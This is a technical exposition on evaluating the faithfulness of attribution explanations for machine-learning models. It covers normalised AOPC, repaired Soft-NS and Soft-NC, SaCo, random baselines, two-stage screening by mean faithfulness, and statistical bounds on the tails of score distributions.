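The best possible AOPC, the average fall in the output as the evaluator removes features in ranked order, depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so both output 1. In a linear model, the true attribution of a feature is its weight times its value, which here equals the weight. Removing features in the true order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 in the second, so the AOPC is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the first scores lower because its model spreads its reliance over more features.

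The highest possible score also depends on how the model combines features. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to its output if either of two features is present, and 0.3 if either of two others is. Removing one feature of a pair changes nothing while the other remains, so no ordering can score above 0.6. If the model instead requires both features of each pair, the best ordering scores 0.925.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve on that input:

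$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The perfect explanations of both linear models now score 1. The correction is large in practice. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

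A staged evaluation usually explains one model, so raw AOPC is often enough for the first stage. It is less reliable in the second stage because the lowest and highest possible scores also differ between inputs, so a perfectly explained review can still land in the tail. Normalising fixes this, but when an input's two limits are nearly equal, a tiny change in the output can greatly change the normalised score, so the evaluator should flag those inputs.

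Finding the exact limits means trying every ordering, and 12 words have 479 million orderings. Edin and colleagues instead use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orderings at each step. With a narrow beam, this took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, but the news articles needed a beam 200 times as wide. The search may also find a large fall in the model's output that occurs only because the input is unlike the training data, and the upper limit would then include the off-distribution error.

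### Scores that reward keeping more words

Two metrics for language models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, avoid a hard cut-off by masking words at random. For Soft-NS, the evaluator scales the attributions to between 0 and 1, keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, and measures how little the model's output changes. If a method gives every word a high attribution, the evaluator keeps more words and the output changes less, whether or not those words are the important ones.

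In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared random attributions with DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, on film reviews with a Llama model. The random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, while DeepLIFT kept 20 words and scored 0.087. A first stage that screened methods by mean Soft-NS score could have passed the random attributions and discarded DeepLIFT.

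Their repair raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected share of words kept equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Two words with attributions 0.64 and 0.16 have a mean of 0.40. If the target mean is 0.60, raising each attribution to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.8 and 0.4 without changing the words' order. The evaluator solves for $\alpha$ separately for each explanation, repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Using a separate $\alpha$ for each explanation also helps the second stage, because a method can give flatter attributions on some reviews than on others and would otherwise keep more words from those reviews.

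After the repair, random attributions had the lowest average Soft-NS on both language models tested. Soft-NC, which removes the words with high attributions instead of keeping them, improved less. Random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on average Soft-NC for one model and two for the other. The method with the best average on the repaired Soft-NC is Huang and Chan's own, introduced in the same paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

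### Order without magnitude

AOPC, deletion and insertion ignore the sizes of the attributions. They also remove features cumulatively, so the evaluator sees the effect of the lowest-ranked pixels only after all the others are gone. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compares three explanations, one of them random, for a photograph of a linnet. With each explanation, the model's confidence falls by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels are removed, and all three get a high AOPC.

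Their alternative is the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo). The evaluator sorts the pixels by attribution, divides them into $K$ equal groups, and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. Let $s_i$ be the total attribution of group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the fall in confidence when only that group is missing. For every pair with $s_i \geq s_j$, the evaluator checks whether $\Delta_i \geq \Delta_j$, as the attributions imply. Then

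$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm (s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)},$$

with a plus sign for each pair that passes and a minus sign for each that fails. Suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and their removal lowers the confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group passes against both of the others, which adds 3 and 5. The second fails against the third, which subtracts 2. The score is 6/10 = 0.6. Multiplying all the attributions by ten changes nothing, unlike with infidelity.

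Random attributions have an expected SaCo of 0, and they scored near 0 on all three image datasets in the experiments. Random attributions sometimes beat published methods under the older metrics. SaCo correlates only weakly with those metrics (0.18 to 0.22), so it measures something different, though not necessarily better.

The choice of $K$ can reverse the ranking of two methods. On ImageNet, increasing $K$ from 5 to 20 groups lowered Transformer Attribution's score from 0.57 to 0.29 and raised ATTCAT's from 0.32 to 0.36. Removing one group at a time also misses redundancy, because if either of two groups is enough for the prediction, removing only one has little effect. And SaCo compares only which fall is larger, so when every fall on an image is tiny, differences of a thousandth can decide the score.

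### When sound metrics disagree

Two metrics can be free of all these faults and still rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues proved that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there is a model and input for which the two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

An invented classifier shows how this happens. For the input "superb", "wonderful", "acting", it outputs a 0.9 probability of a positive review. "Superb" alone gives 0.6 and "wonderful" alone gives 0.3. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.8, deleting "wonderful" lowers it to 0.65, and deleting "acting" leaves it at 0.9. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top-ranked word, and infidelity averages over the three single-word deletions.

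| Explanation | "superb" | "wonderful" | "acting" | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.96 |

A scores better than B on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness and infidelity. C scores better than A on comprehensiveness but far worse on infidelity. These results are all correct because the metrics measure different properties. "Superb" has the largest effect on its own, removing "wonderful" lowers the model's score most, and C orders the words correctly but gives amounts ten times too large.

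The proof shows that reversals exist, but not that they are common. The LATEC benchmark, presented by Klein, Lüth and colleagues in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, gives some idea of how common they are. It covers 17 attribution and attention methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It uses images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with three datasets and three model architectures for each data type. There are 7,560 combinations, excluding pairings where a method does not apply.

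Faithfulness metrics can rank the same method very differently. On images, LRP Attention came first of 17 methods on three faithfulness metrics and last on a fourth. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For faithfulness on images, they did in 44% of cases on average, with 100% for Expected Gradients and 0% for Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. An evaluator's choice of a single metric can therefore largely determine which method ranks first.

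Klein and colleagues respond by using many metrics. They rank the methods by median score on each metric, then report each method's average rank and the standard deviation of its ranks. Averaging makes it hard for a method to win through a lucky choice of metric, and the standard deviation shows how much the metrics disagree. The approach has two weaknesses for screening. Ranks don't show whether the best method is good enough, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark compares methods without establishing how faithful any one of them is. The metrics are also not independent, since several of the 11 remove features in ranked order and record the output. The average rank therefore counts that design several times.

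Shanklin and colleagues want the evaluator to decide what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine them, and to justify those choices by the explanation's intended use. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a diagnostic model depends on a hospital's watermark. Comprehensiveness is directly relevant to that question, and a poor sufficiency score would be no reason to reject the explanation. However, an evaluator can find a justification for whichever metric favours their own method. Choosing the claim well also doesn't solve the problems of black patches or unequal limits.

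The two responses are compatible if the evaluator first decides which claim to test. An evaluator testing dependence, for example, can measure it in several ways that differ only in incidental choices, such as the replacement value or the number of features removed. If the results disagree, the measurement may be unreliable. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, however, may disagree only because they measure different properties, and averaging them would hide that.

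### Checks to run before the first stage

The easiest check is to score random explanations on the same inputs, with the same number of features kept or removed. If a candidate method does not score better than they do, either the method or the metric has failed, and the evaluator needs the other checks to find out which. The evaluator should draw several random explanations for each input and look at their individual scores as well as the mean. If random explanations score well on some inputs, a good score on those inputs is weak evidence of faithfulness.

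The next test, from Zheng and colleagues, checks whether a metric ranks noisier versions of a method lower. It doesn't require knowing the true explanation, but the method must be good enough that adding noise makes it worse. A metric that fails this test is not fit to rank real methods, which probably differ by less than the noisy versions do.

The evaluator can also build models whose true explanation is known, such as the linear models of Edin and colleagues. The true attribution should get the best score the metric allows on every input. If its scores vary, the variation comes from the metric rather than from the quality of the explanations. For circuits, the small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit serves the same purpose. A metric must pass this check, but passing is not enough. A linear model applies the same weights to a blank patch as to any other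 input, so it cannot reveal the off-distribution fault, and the evaluator still has to run the random and noisy explanations on the real model.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat these checks with a different replacement value, a different number of groups or a different share of words kept. If the noisy versions rank in the expected order under one setting but not another, the evaluator should justify the choice of setting. These checks should be finished before anyone scores the candidate methods, because it is hard to choose a setting fairly after learning which method each one favours.

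## The first stage: screening by mean faithfulness

The first stage rejects methods with low mean faithfulness, and the rest still have to pass the second stage.

### Running the screen

The evaluator begins by fixing everything that could change the scores: the metric and its settings, the model, the test inputs and, for a language model, the wording of the prompt. The prompt can change the scores considerably. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had GPT-2 classify sentences from film reviews and tested explanations based on its attention weights. The words that these explanations picked out beat random words 73% of the time with the standard prompt, but only 43% of the time with a shorter one. An evaluator who chose the prompt after seeing these results could choose whether the method passed.

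GPT-2 classified only 52% of the sentences correctly with the first prompt and 59% with the second, so there was not much behaviour to explain. Arad and colleagues avoid this problem by including a model on a task only if its accuracy is at least 75%. The evaluator can also exclude individual inputs that cannot give a meaningful score. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a study of self-consistency, uses automated checks for this. One of its tests adds "None of the above" to a multiple-choice question, which makes sense only for some questions, so a check excludes the others from the reported averages but keeps a record of them. In a faithfulness evaluation, the evaluator might exclude reviews whose lowest and highest possible scores are almost equal. The decision must not depend on how any candidate method scored on the input, or the evaluator could delete the failures that the second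 stage is meant to find.

The evaluator then scores every candidate on every input, along with random explanations that select the same number of features. Basu and Chakraborty match this number on each input, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* matches the average across the dataset. If every text gets that average, the random baseline removes too many words from short texts and too few from long ones, which makes it too hard to beat on short texts and too easy on long ones.

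For each method, the evaluator computes the mean score and a 95% confidence interval,

$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-sample scores and $n$ is the number of independent inputs. Related inputs do not each count as one. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, study models that estimate a person's age from brain scans, and have 1,297 scans from 613 people. They average the measurements within each person before averaging over people, so $n$ should be a number of people, not of scans.

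Suppose three methods explain 200 film reviews, the metric runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluator sets a threshold of 0.40. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 for each method, each mean has a margin of about 0.04.

- Method A has a mean of 0.72, and the evaluator keeps it.
- Method B has a mean of 0.42, and its interval of 0.38 to 0.46 includes the threshold. The evaluator can score more reviews or keep B provisionally.
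- Method C has a mean of 0.33. Its whole interval, 0.29 to 0.37, is below 0.40, so the evaluator discards it.

Wrongly keeping a doubtful method is safer than wrongly discarding it, because the evaluator will examine its scores in the second stage, while nobody is likely to look again at a discarded method. A method also has to score higher than the random explanations. The evaluator checks this by subtracting the random score from the method's score on each input and computing an interval for the mean difference. If that interval includes zero, even a high mean is poor evidence of faithfulness.

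The evaluator should repeat the screen for each model and task. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, a circuit method called Isolating Path Effects had a CMD (the distance between circuit and model) of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. Its CMD for Qwen-2.5 on the same task was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. Arad and colleagues rank the methods and show random circuits for comparison, but they don't set a pass mark.

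### What the mean can prove

Let $F$ be a faithfulness score between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, and suppose the evaluator counts any score below $t$ as a failure. Each input that scores at least $t$ contributes at least $t$ to the average, and every other input contributes at least 0. So $\mu \geq t\,P(F \geq t)$, which rearranges to

$$P(F < t) \geq 1 - \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

If mean faithfulness is 0.4, at least half the inputs must score below 0.8. The share is exactly half when half the inputs score 0.8 and the rest score 0.

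Applying the same argument to the shortfall $1 - F$ gives

$$P(F \leq t) \leq \frac{1-\mu}{1-t}.$$

This generalizes the earlier limit, under which up to 10% of inputs can score 0.5 or less when the mean is 0.95. We cannot tell from the mean whether the true share is 10% or zero.

The two inequalities are symmetric, but rejecting a method and approving it require different evidence. An evaluator can reject a method because failures are common, which a low mean can prove. Approval requires knowing that failures are rare, and a high mean proves this only if it is nearly perfect. For example, the mean must be at least 0.995 to guarantee that at most 1% of inputs score 0.5 or less.

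A low mean also has limits as evidence. The first inequality is informative only when $t$ is above $\mu$. A mean of 0.4 proves nothing about scores below 0.3, because every input could score exactly 0.4. The evaluator should therefore derive the threshold from the definition of failure. If a failure rate of $q$ would be unacceptable, the threshold is

$$\tau = t\,(1-q).$$

If failure is a score below 0.5 and $q = 0.2$, this gives the 0.40 threshold used above. Any method with a true mean below 0.40 must fail on more than 20% of inputs. A stricter threshold of 0.60 would also discard some methods that never score below 0.5.

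The inequalities concern the true mean, so the evaluator should use the upper end of the interval when rejecting a method. For method C the upper end is 0.37, so at least 26% of reviews score below 0.5.

Each inequality relies on one end of the scale. Rejection relies on a lowest possible score. If that is $a$ instead of 0, the first inequality becomes

$$P(F < t) \geq \frac{t-\mu}{t-a}.$$

Comprehensiveness can go as low as −1, so a mean of 0.2 with $t = 0.5$ guarantees only that at least 20% of cases fail. If the score could not go below 0, at least 60% would have to fail.

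Infidelity, where lower is better, has a best possible value but no worst. A low mean infidelity therefore limits the share of bad explanations, but a high one does not prove that they are common, since it may come from a single extreme input. The normalised faithfulness of a circuit has no limit in either direction. A circuit that matches the model on nine prompts, scoring 1 on each, but scores −5 on a tenth has a mean of 0.4. For such scores the evaluator can screen by the median, since a median of 0.4 proves that at least half the inputs score 0.4 or less, whatever the range. The evaluator can also use the share of random explanations that the method beats, which always lies between 0 and 1.

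### Noise and sample size

Individual scores are noisy, which is another reason to start with the mean. In the F-Fidelity metric of Zheng and colleagues, an input's score is essentially the share of random deletions that turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the true share is 0.5 and the evaluator makes 50 deletions, the score has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.64, which is too wide for the evaluator to conclude much about the explanation. But when the evaluator averages over 500 inputs, this noise adds only about 0.003 to the standard error of the mean.

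To estimate a mean to within a margin of $\varepsilon$, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

inputs. For $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 139. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 385 inputs are always enough for that margin. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as many inputs, or 554 when $\sigma = 0.3$. The test sets that Arad and colleagues use range from 50 multiple-choice questions about colours to 1,188 science questions. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the margins would be 0.08 and 0.02, though unbounded circuit scores may well vary more than this. Measuring the tail takes considerably more data than measuring the mean.

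The standard deviation in these formulas already includes the noise. If the true quality of the explanations varies between inputs with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, a single comparison has noise $\sigma_w$, and the evaluator makes $m$ comparisons per input, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}.$$

Increasing $m$ reduces only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_b = 0.3$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$. For a margin of 0.05, an evaluator making 50 comparisons per input needs 144 inputs, or 7,200 comparisons. With five comparisons per input, the evaluator needs 188 inputs but only 940 comparisons. Five comparisons per input are enough to screen a method, though far too few to judge any one explanation. The evaluator can therefore screen every candidate with few comparisons per input and reserve the repeated measurements for the methods that pass. The saving is smaller if producing an explanation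 takes much more computation than scoring it.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from input to input. If deleting words raises every score by 0.2, the mean will be 0.2 too high no matter how many inputs are scored.

### Testing against random explanations

Basu and Chakraborty's framework addresses both chance and this kind of shared error. They keep the top-ranked 20% of the tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives. If $R$ is the set of tokens kept and $\varnothing$ is an empty input,

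$$\text{retention} = \frac{p(x^{R}) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}.$$

In their example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty input. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

To judge whether 0.79 is good, they draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and compute the retention of each. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A random explanation would have an average win rate of about 50%. They also compute a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

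$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}.$$

Here the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a 92% win rate on one sentence is not significant at the usual 5% level. The average win rate over a dataset is much more informative, because a random explanation's average over 500 inputs would usually fall within 2.5 percentage points of 50%.

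The main experiments cover seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. They test attributions from attention weights and from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Basu and Chakraborty find that 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method have win rates below 50% under deletion, and 14 of them use gradients. They describe all 18 as worse than random, which is too strong for the six between 47% and 50% because those are hard to distinguish from random. This hardly matters for the first stage, since a method that is no better than random should not pass.

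Raw scores would not have revealed this. In a separate test on BERT, an older language model, LIME had a mean sufficiency (higher is better) of 0.62 on sentences from film reviews, but it beat the random sets significantly on only 11% of them. On full-length reviews, gradients had a lower mean sufficiency, 0.52, but beat the random sets significantly on 57% of them. A threshold of 0.60 on the raw scores would have kept LIME for the sentences and discarded gradients for the reviews.

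However, these significance rates are coarse. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so after the correction for testing 500 inputs at once, no input can count as significant unless at least 50 do. This probably explains why all the published rates are either 0% or above 10%. A method with a rate of 0% may therefore still beat chance on some inputs.

Basu and Chakraborty also vary how they remove the other tokens. They use either deletion, which drops the tokens, or retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples in the dataset after filtering out words that would give away the label. The table shows average win rates for four cases. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and IMDB consists of long film reviews.

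| Model and dataset | Attribution | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is slightly better than gradients under deletion but worse than random under infill, a gap of 44 percentage points that more inputs would not close. This is an extreme case. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, attention's median gap was 1.7 points.

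Basu and Chakraborty argue that comparing an explanation with random sets cancels the effect of unnatural inputs, because the random sets go through the same deletion. A gap of 44 points suggests that the cancellation is incomplete, at least in some cases. But the text borrowed for infill can add evidence that competes with the words the explanation kept. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the results for both deletion and infill, and treating them as bounds when they differ. In the first stage, the cautious rule would be to discard a method only if it fails under both, and to record any method that passes under just one.

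### Published gates and phased designs

Qiao and colleagues have a pass mark of their own, which they apply to individual claims. Their models estimate age from the strength of the connections between 81 brain regions. A claim states that strengthening a particular connection raises the predicted age, or that it lowers it. To test the claim, they shift that connection slightly up and down in every scan and check whether the prediction moves in the claimed direction. They do this for five models, trained from different random seeds. If $A_s$ is the share of scans on which model $s$ responds as claimed, the claim passes when

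$$A_s > 0.5 \quad \text{for at least four of the five models.}$$

Under the four-of-five rule, 29 of 32 claims passed. This rule judges one claim on several models, whereas screening by the mean judges a whole method on one model. The two can also give different results on the same scores. A claim with shares of 0.51 in four models and 0 in the fifth would pass with an average of about 0.41, while a claim with shares of 1 in three models and 0.5 in the other two would fail with an average of 0.80. The four-of-five rule makes sense for finding results that survive retraining, but it is less suitable for measuring how well a method explains one particular model.

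Qiao and colleagues report that the gate improved the claims on new scans and newly trained models. The share of correct directions rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The share of claims that reappeared, with the same connection still important and the same direction, rose from 0.45 to 0.65. By dropping three of the 32 claims, the gate could raise the second share from 0.45 to at most 0.50, even if none of the three ever reappeared. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence that the gate helps.

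Other frameworks put different kinds of test in sequence. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) test the algorithm before they test its users because, they argue, users' trust is irrelevant if the explanation does not reflect what caused the prediction. They try this on a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with heatmaps from GradCAM. They leave out faithfulness metrics because a review of ten found none that was perfect. This standard is very demanding, much like the yes-or-no test that no explanation method can pass.

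Amengual-Alcover and colleagues test robustness instead, meaning how little the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. On their scale, 0 is best, 1 is worst, and anything up to 0.10 is acceptable. GradCAM passed with a mean of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.108. But if every image had scored between 0 and 0.10, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.04 with that mean, so some of the heatmaps must have exceeded the limit. In the next phase, two specialists used the system, and their trust scores were 0.16 and 0.03, where 1 is complete trust. The researchers then sent the system back for improvement because of these scores.

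This design screens by mean robustness rather than mean faithfulness. A method that drew the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust, whether or not the heatmap was faithful. The next phase examines users' trust rather than the images with the worst scores.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025) proposes a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. It assesses consistency, which is much the same as robustness, then plausibility, fidelity to the model and finally usefulness to clinicians. Leaving usefulness until last is reasonable, because the framework is partly meant to reduce the need for user studies. Putting plausibility before fidelity is harder to defend if the evaluator discards methods along the way. If a model detects breast lesions by relying on a mark in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the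 mark, and the evaluator would reject it as implausible before testing its fidelity. The remaining methods could be the ones that fail to reveal the model's mistake.

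## The second stage: measuring spread and tails

Suppose two new methods, A and B, both pass the screen with a mean of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 1,000 inputs, method A's scores are spread evenly from 0.87 to 0.93, while method B scores 1 on 900 inputs and 0 on the other 100. All of A's explanations are fairly good, but a tenth of B's are worthless. An evaluator can use several measures to look for this difference, but some of them do not detect it.

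| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.90 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| Interquartile range | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5th percentile | 0.873 | 0 |
| Failure rate (scores below 0.5) | 0% | 10% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.87 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.87 | 0 |

The median and the interquartile range both make B look better than A, because neither depends on how low the worst 10% of scores are.

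### What each measure detects and misses

The standard deviation uses every score, so a few hundred inputs are usually enough to estimate it. But it treats unusually good scores like unusually bad ones. A method that scores 0.6 on 900 inputs and 1 on 100 has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.12. A method that scores 0.68 on 900 inputs and 0.28 on 100 has the same mean and standard deviation, even though only the 0.28s are a problem.

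Together with the mean, the standard deviation does limit how many inputs can score badly. If the mean is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, then for any $t$ below $\mu$,

$$P(F \leq t) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\mu - t)^2}.$$

For method A, at most 0.19% of inputs can score 0.5 or less, whereas the limit from the mean alone would be 20%. A larger standard deviation makes this kind of limit much less useful. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, test a way of tracing a language model's answer back to sentences in the prompt. They use maths problems where they know which sentences matter, and measure the share of those sentences that receive roughly equal credit. In one comparison on 250 problems, their method scores 0.635 ± 0.28 and the older approach 0.551 ± 0.28, where the second number is the standard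 deviation over problems. The standard error of each mean is only about 0.018, so the gap between the means is probably real, but the standard deviation is more than three times as large as that gap.

These figures also don't determine the shape of the tail. A method could get 0.635 ± 0.28 by scoring about 0.76 on 84% of problems and 0 on the rest, or by scoring 0.915 on half the problems and 0.355 on the other half.

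The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It describes the spread on ordinary inputs well, and a few extreme values cannot distort it. For the same reason, almost a quarter of the inputs could fail completely without affecting it.

A low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, is the score that the worst 5% of inputs do not exceed. It can miss failures that are slightly rarer than the chosen percentage. If a method scores 0 on 40 inputs out of 1,000 and 1 on the rest, its 5th percentile is 1.

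The failure rate is the easiest measure to explain and to bound, but it doesn't reflect how severe the failures are. If B scored 0.49 on its 100 bad inputs instead of 0, its failure rate would still be 10%. The rate also depends on the minimum acceptable score, which the evaluator should fix and justify before seeing the results.

The mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of inputs is known in finance as conditional value at risk. If $F^{-1}(p)$ is the score at quantile $p$, then

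$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

In a sample of 1,000 with $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the average of the 50 lowest scores. For the method that fails on 40 inputs, it is the average of 40 zeros and 10 ones, or 0.2, so it reflects the failures that the 5th percentile misses. But it is the same for a method that scores 0 on 10% of inputs as for one that scores 0 on half of them, since the worst 5% average 0 in both cases. It therefore works best alongside the failure rate.

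The minimum depends too much on sample size to be a good basis for comparison. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest would be about 0.01 on average in a sample of 100 and about 0.001 in a sample of 1,000. The minimum may also be an artefact, for example when a normalised score has a denominator close to zero. Still, the lowest-scoring inputs are the ones to inspect by hand.

The failure rate and the mean of the worst 5% cover most of what matters when relying on individual explanations. The standard deviation is worth adding because other papers report it.

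### How many inputs the tail needs

The sample of 139 inputs was large enough to estimate the mean, but its worst 5% is only seven inputs, too few to describe a tail.

Finding no failures in a sample does not show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

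$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For the sample sizes that matter here, this limit is close to $3/n$. An evaluator who scores 200 film reviews and finds no failures can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. The smallest test set that Arad and colleagues use has 50 inputs, for which the limit is 5.8%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs needed if none fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
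| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These sample sizes are the smallest possible because they allow no failures. If the evaluator plans to tolerate one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 473 inputs instead of 299. The evaluator has to choose the number of tolerated failures in advance. If they start with 299 inputs, find a failure and then add inputs until the result looks acceptable, the confidence level is no longer 95%.

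When rare failures do appear in a sample, the uncertainty about their rate is large relative to the rate. Ten failures in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The same sample would give a fairly good estimate of method B's failure rate, with an interval from 8.2% to 12.0%.

If several methods reach the second stage and the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all the claims together, each claim needs a stricter limit. For three methods, the evaluator can replace 0.05 with 0.05/3. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for each method then takes 408 inputs, which the methods can share.

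### Bounds on the whole distribution

The limit on the failure rate applies to one minimum score, chosen in advance. An evaluator who wants to look at the scores first, or to make claims about several quantiles, needs a bound on the whole distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. Let $F(x)$ be the true share of inputs that score $x$ or less, and $F_n(x)$ the share in the sample. With a probability of at least 95%, the two differ at every $x$ by no more than

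$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 inputs, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.043. Method B scores 0 on 10% of the sample, so the true share is between 5.7% and 14.3%. This interval is wider than the one from counting failures because its guarantee holds for all scores at once.

The band has the same width everywhere, so it is a poor tool for measuring tails. For a one-sided limit, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.039. Method A had no failures in 1,000 inputs, but the band can rule out only failure rates above 3.9%, while the zero-failure formula rules out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 14,979 inputs without a failure using the band, compared with 299 using the formula.

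The guarantee is even weaker for the mean of the worst 5%. The evaluator has to allow for 3.9% of inputs scoring 0, which is most of the worst 5%, so the guaranteed tail mean for method A is only about 0.20, although the sample value is 0.87. Using only the lowest score gives a better guarantee. By the same reasoning as for zero failures, at most 0.3% of inputs score below the sample minimum, with 95% confidence. Even if all of those score 0, the worst 5% still average at least 0.82.

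Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, turn this idea into a general procedure. They designed it for the errors of predictive models, but it needs only independent losses, so an evaluator can use 1 minus the faithfulness score as the loss. It has four steps:

1. Sort the $n$ losses from smallest to largest.
2. For each rank $i$, find a number $b_i$ such that, with 95% confidence for all ranks at once, at least a share $b_i$ of all inputs have a loss no larger than the $i$-th one.
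3. Assign the share that remains after the last rank to the largest possible loss.
4. Compute any quantile, tail mean or overall mean from this pessimistic distribution.

All the results are upper limits on the true values, with 95% confidence that they all hold at once. The evaluator can therefore decide after seeing the data whether to report the worst 5% or the worst 10%. But Step 3 requires the loss to have a maximum. A circuit's normalised faithfulness can fall without limit, so the procedure can bound its quantiles but can't give a finite bound on its tail mean.

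The quality of the guarantee depends on the choice of the $b_i$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ at every rank. Snell and colleagues prefer a method based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which allows for less uncertainty at the extremes of the sample, where the ranks are more informative. They also introduce a truncated version that ignores ranks outside the tail, so that the entire permitted 5% chance of error is reserved for the part of the distribution the evaluator needs.

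Their experiments on an object-detection model used 500 images to choose one of 500 settings and then bound its average loss on the worst 10% of images, with losses ranging from 0 to 1. With a band of constant width, the bound was 0.971, while the actual average on the worst 10% of test images was 0.228. With the truncated method, the bound was 0.419 and the actual average 0.207. The first bound is so weak because the band is about 0.096 wide with 500 images and a correction for 500 settings, so nearly all of the worst 10% has to count as complete failure, a loss of 1. An evaluator comparing three explanation methods would need a much smaller correction.

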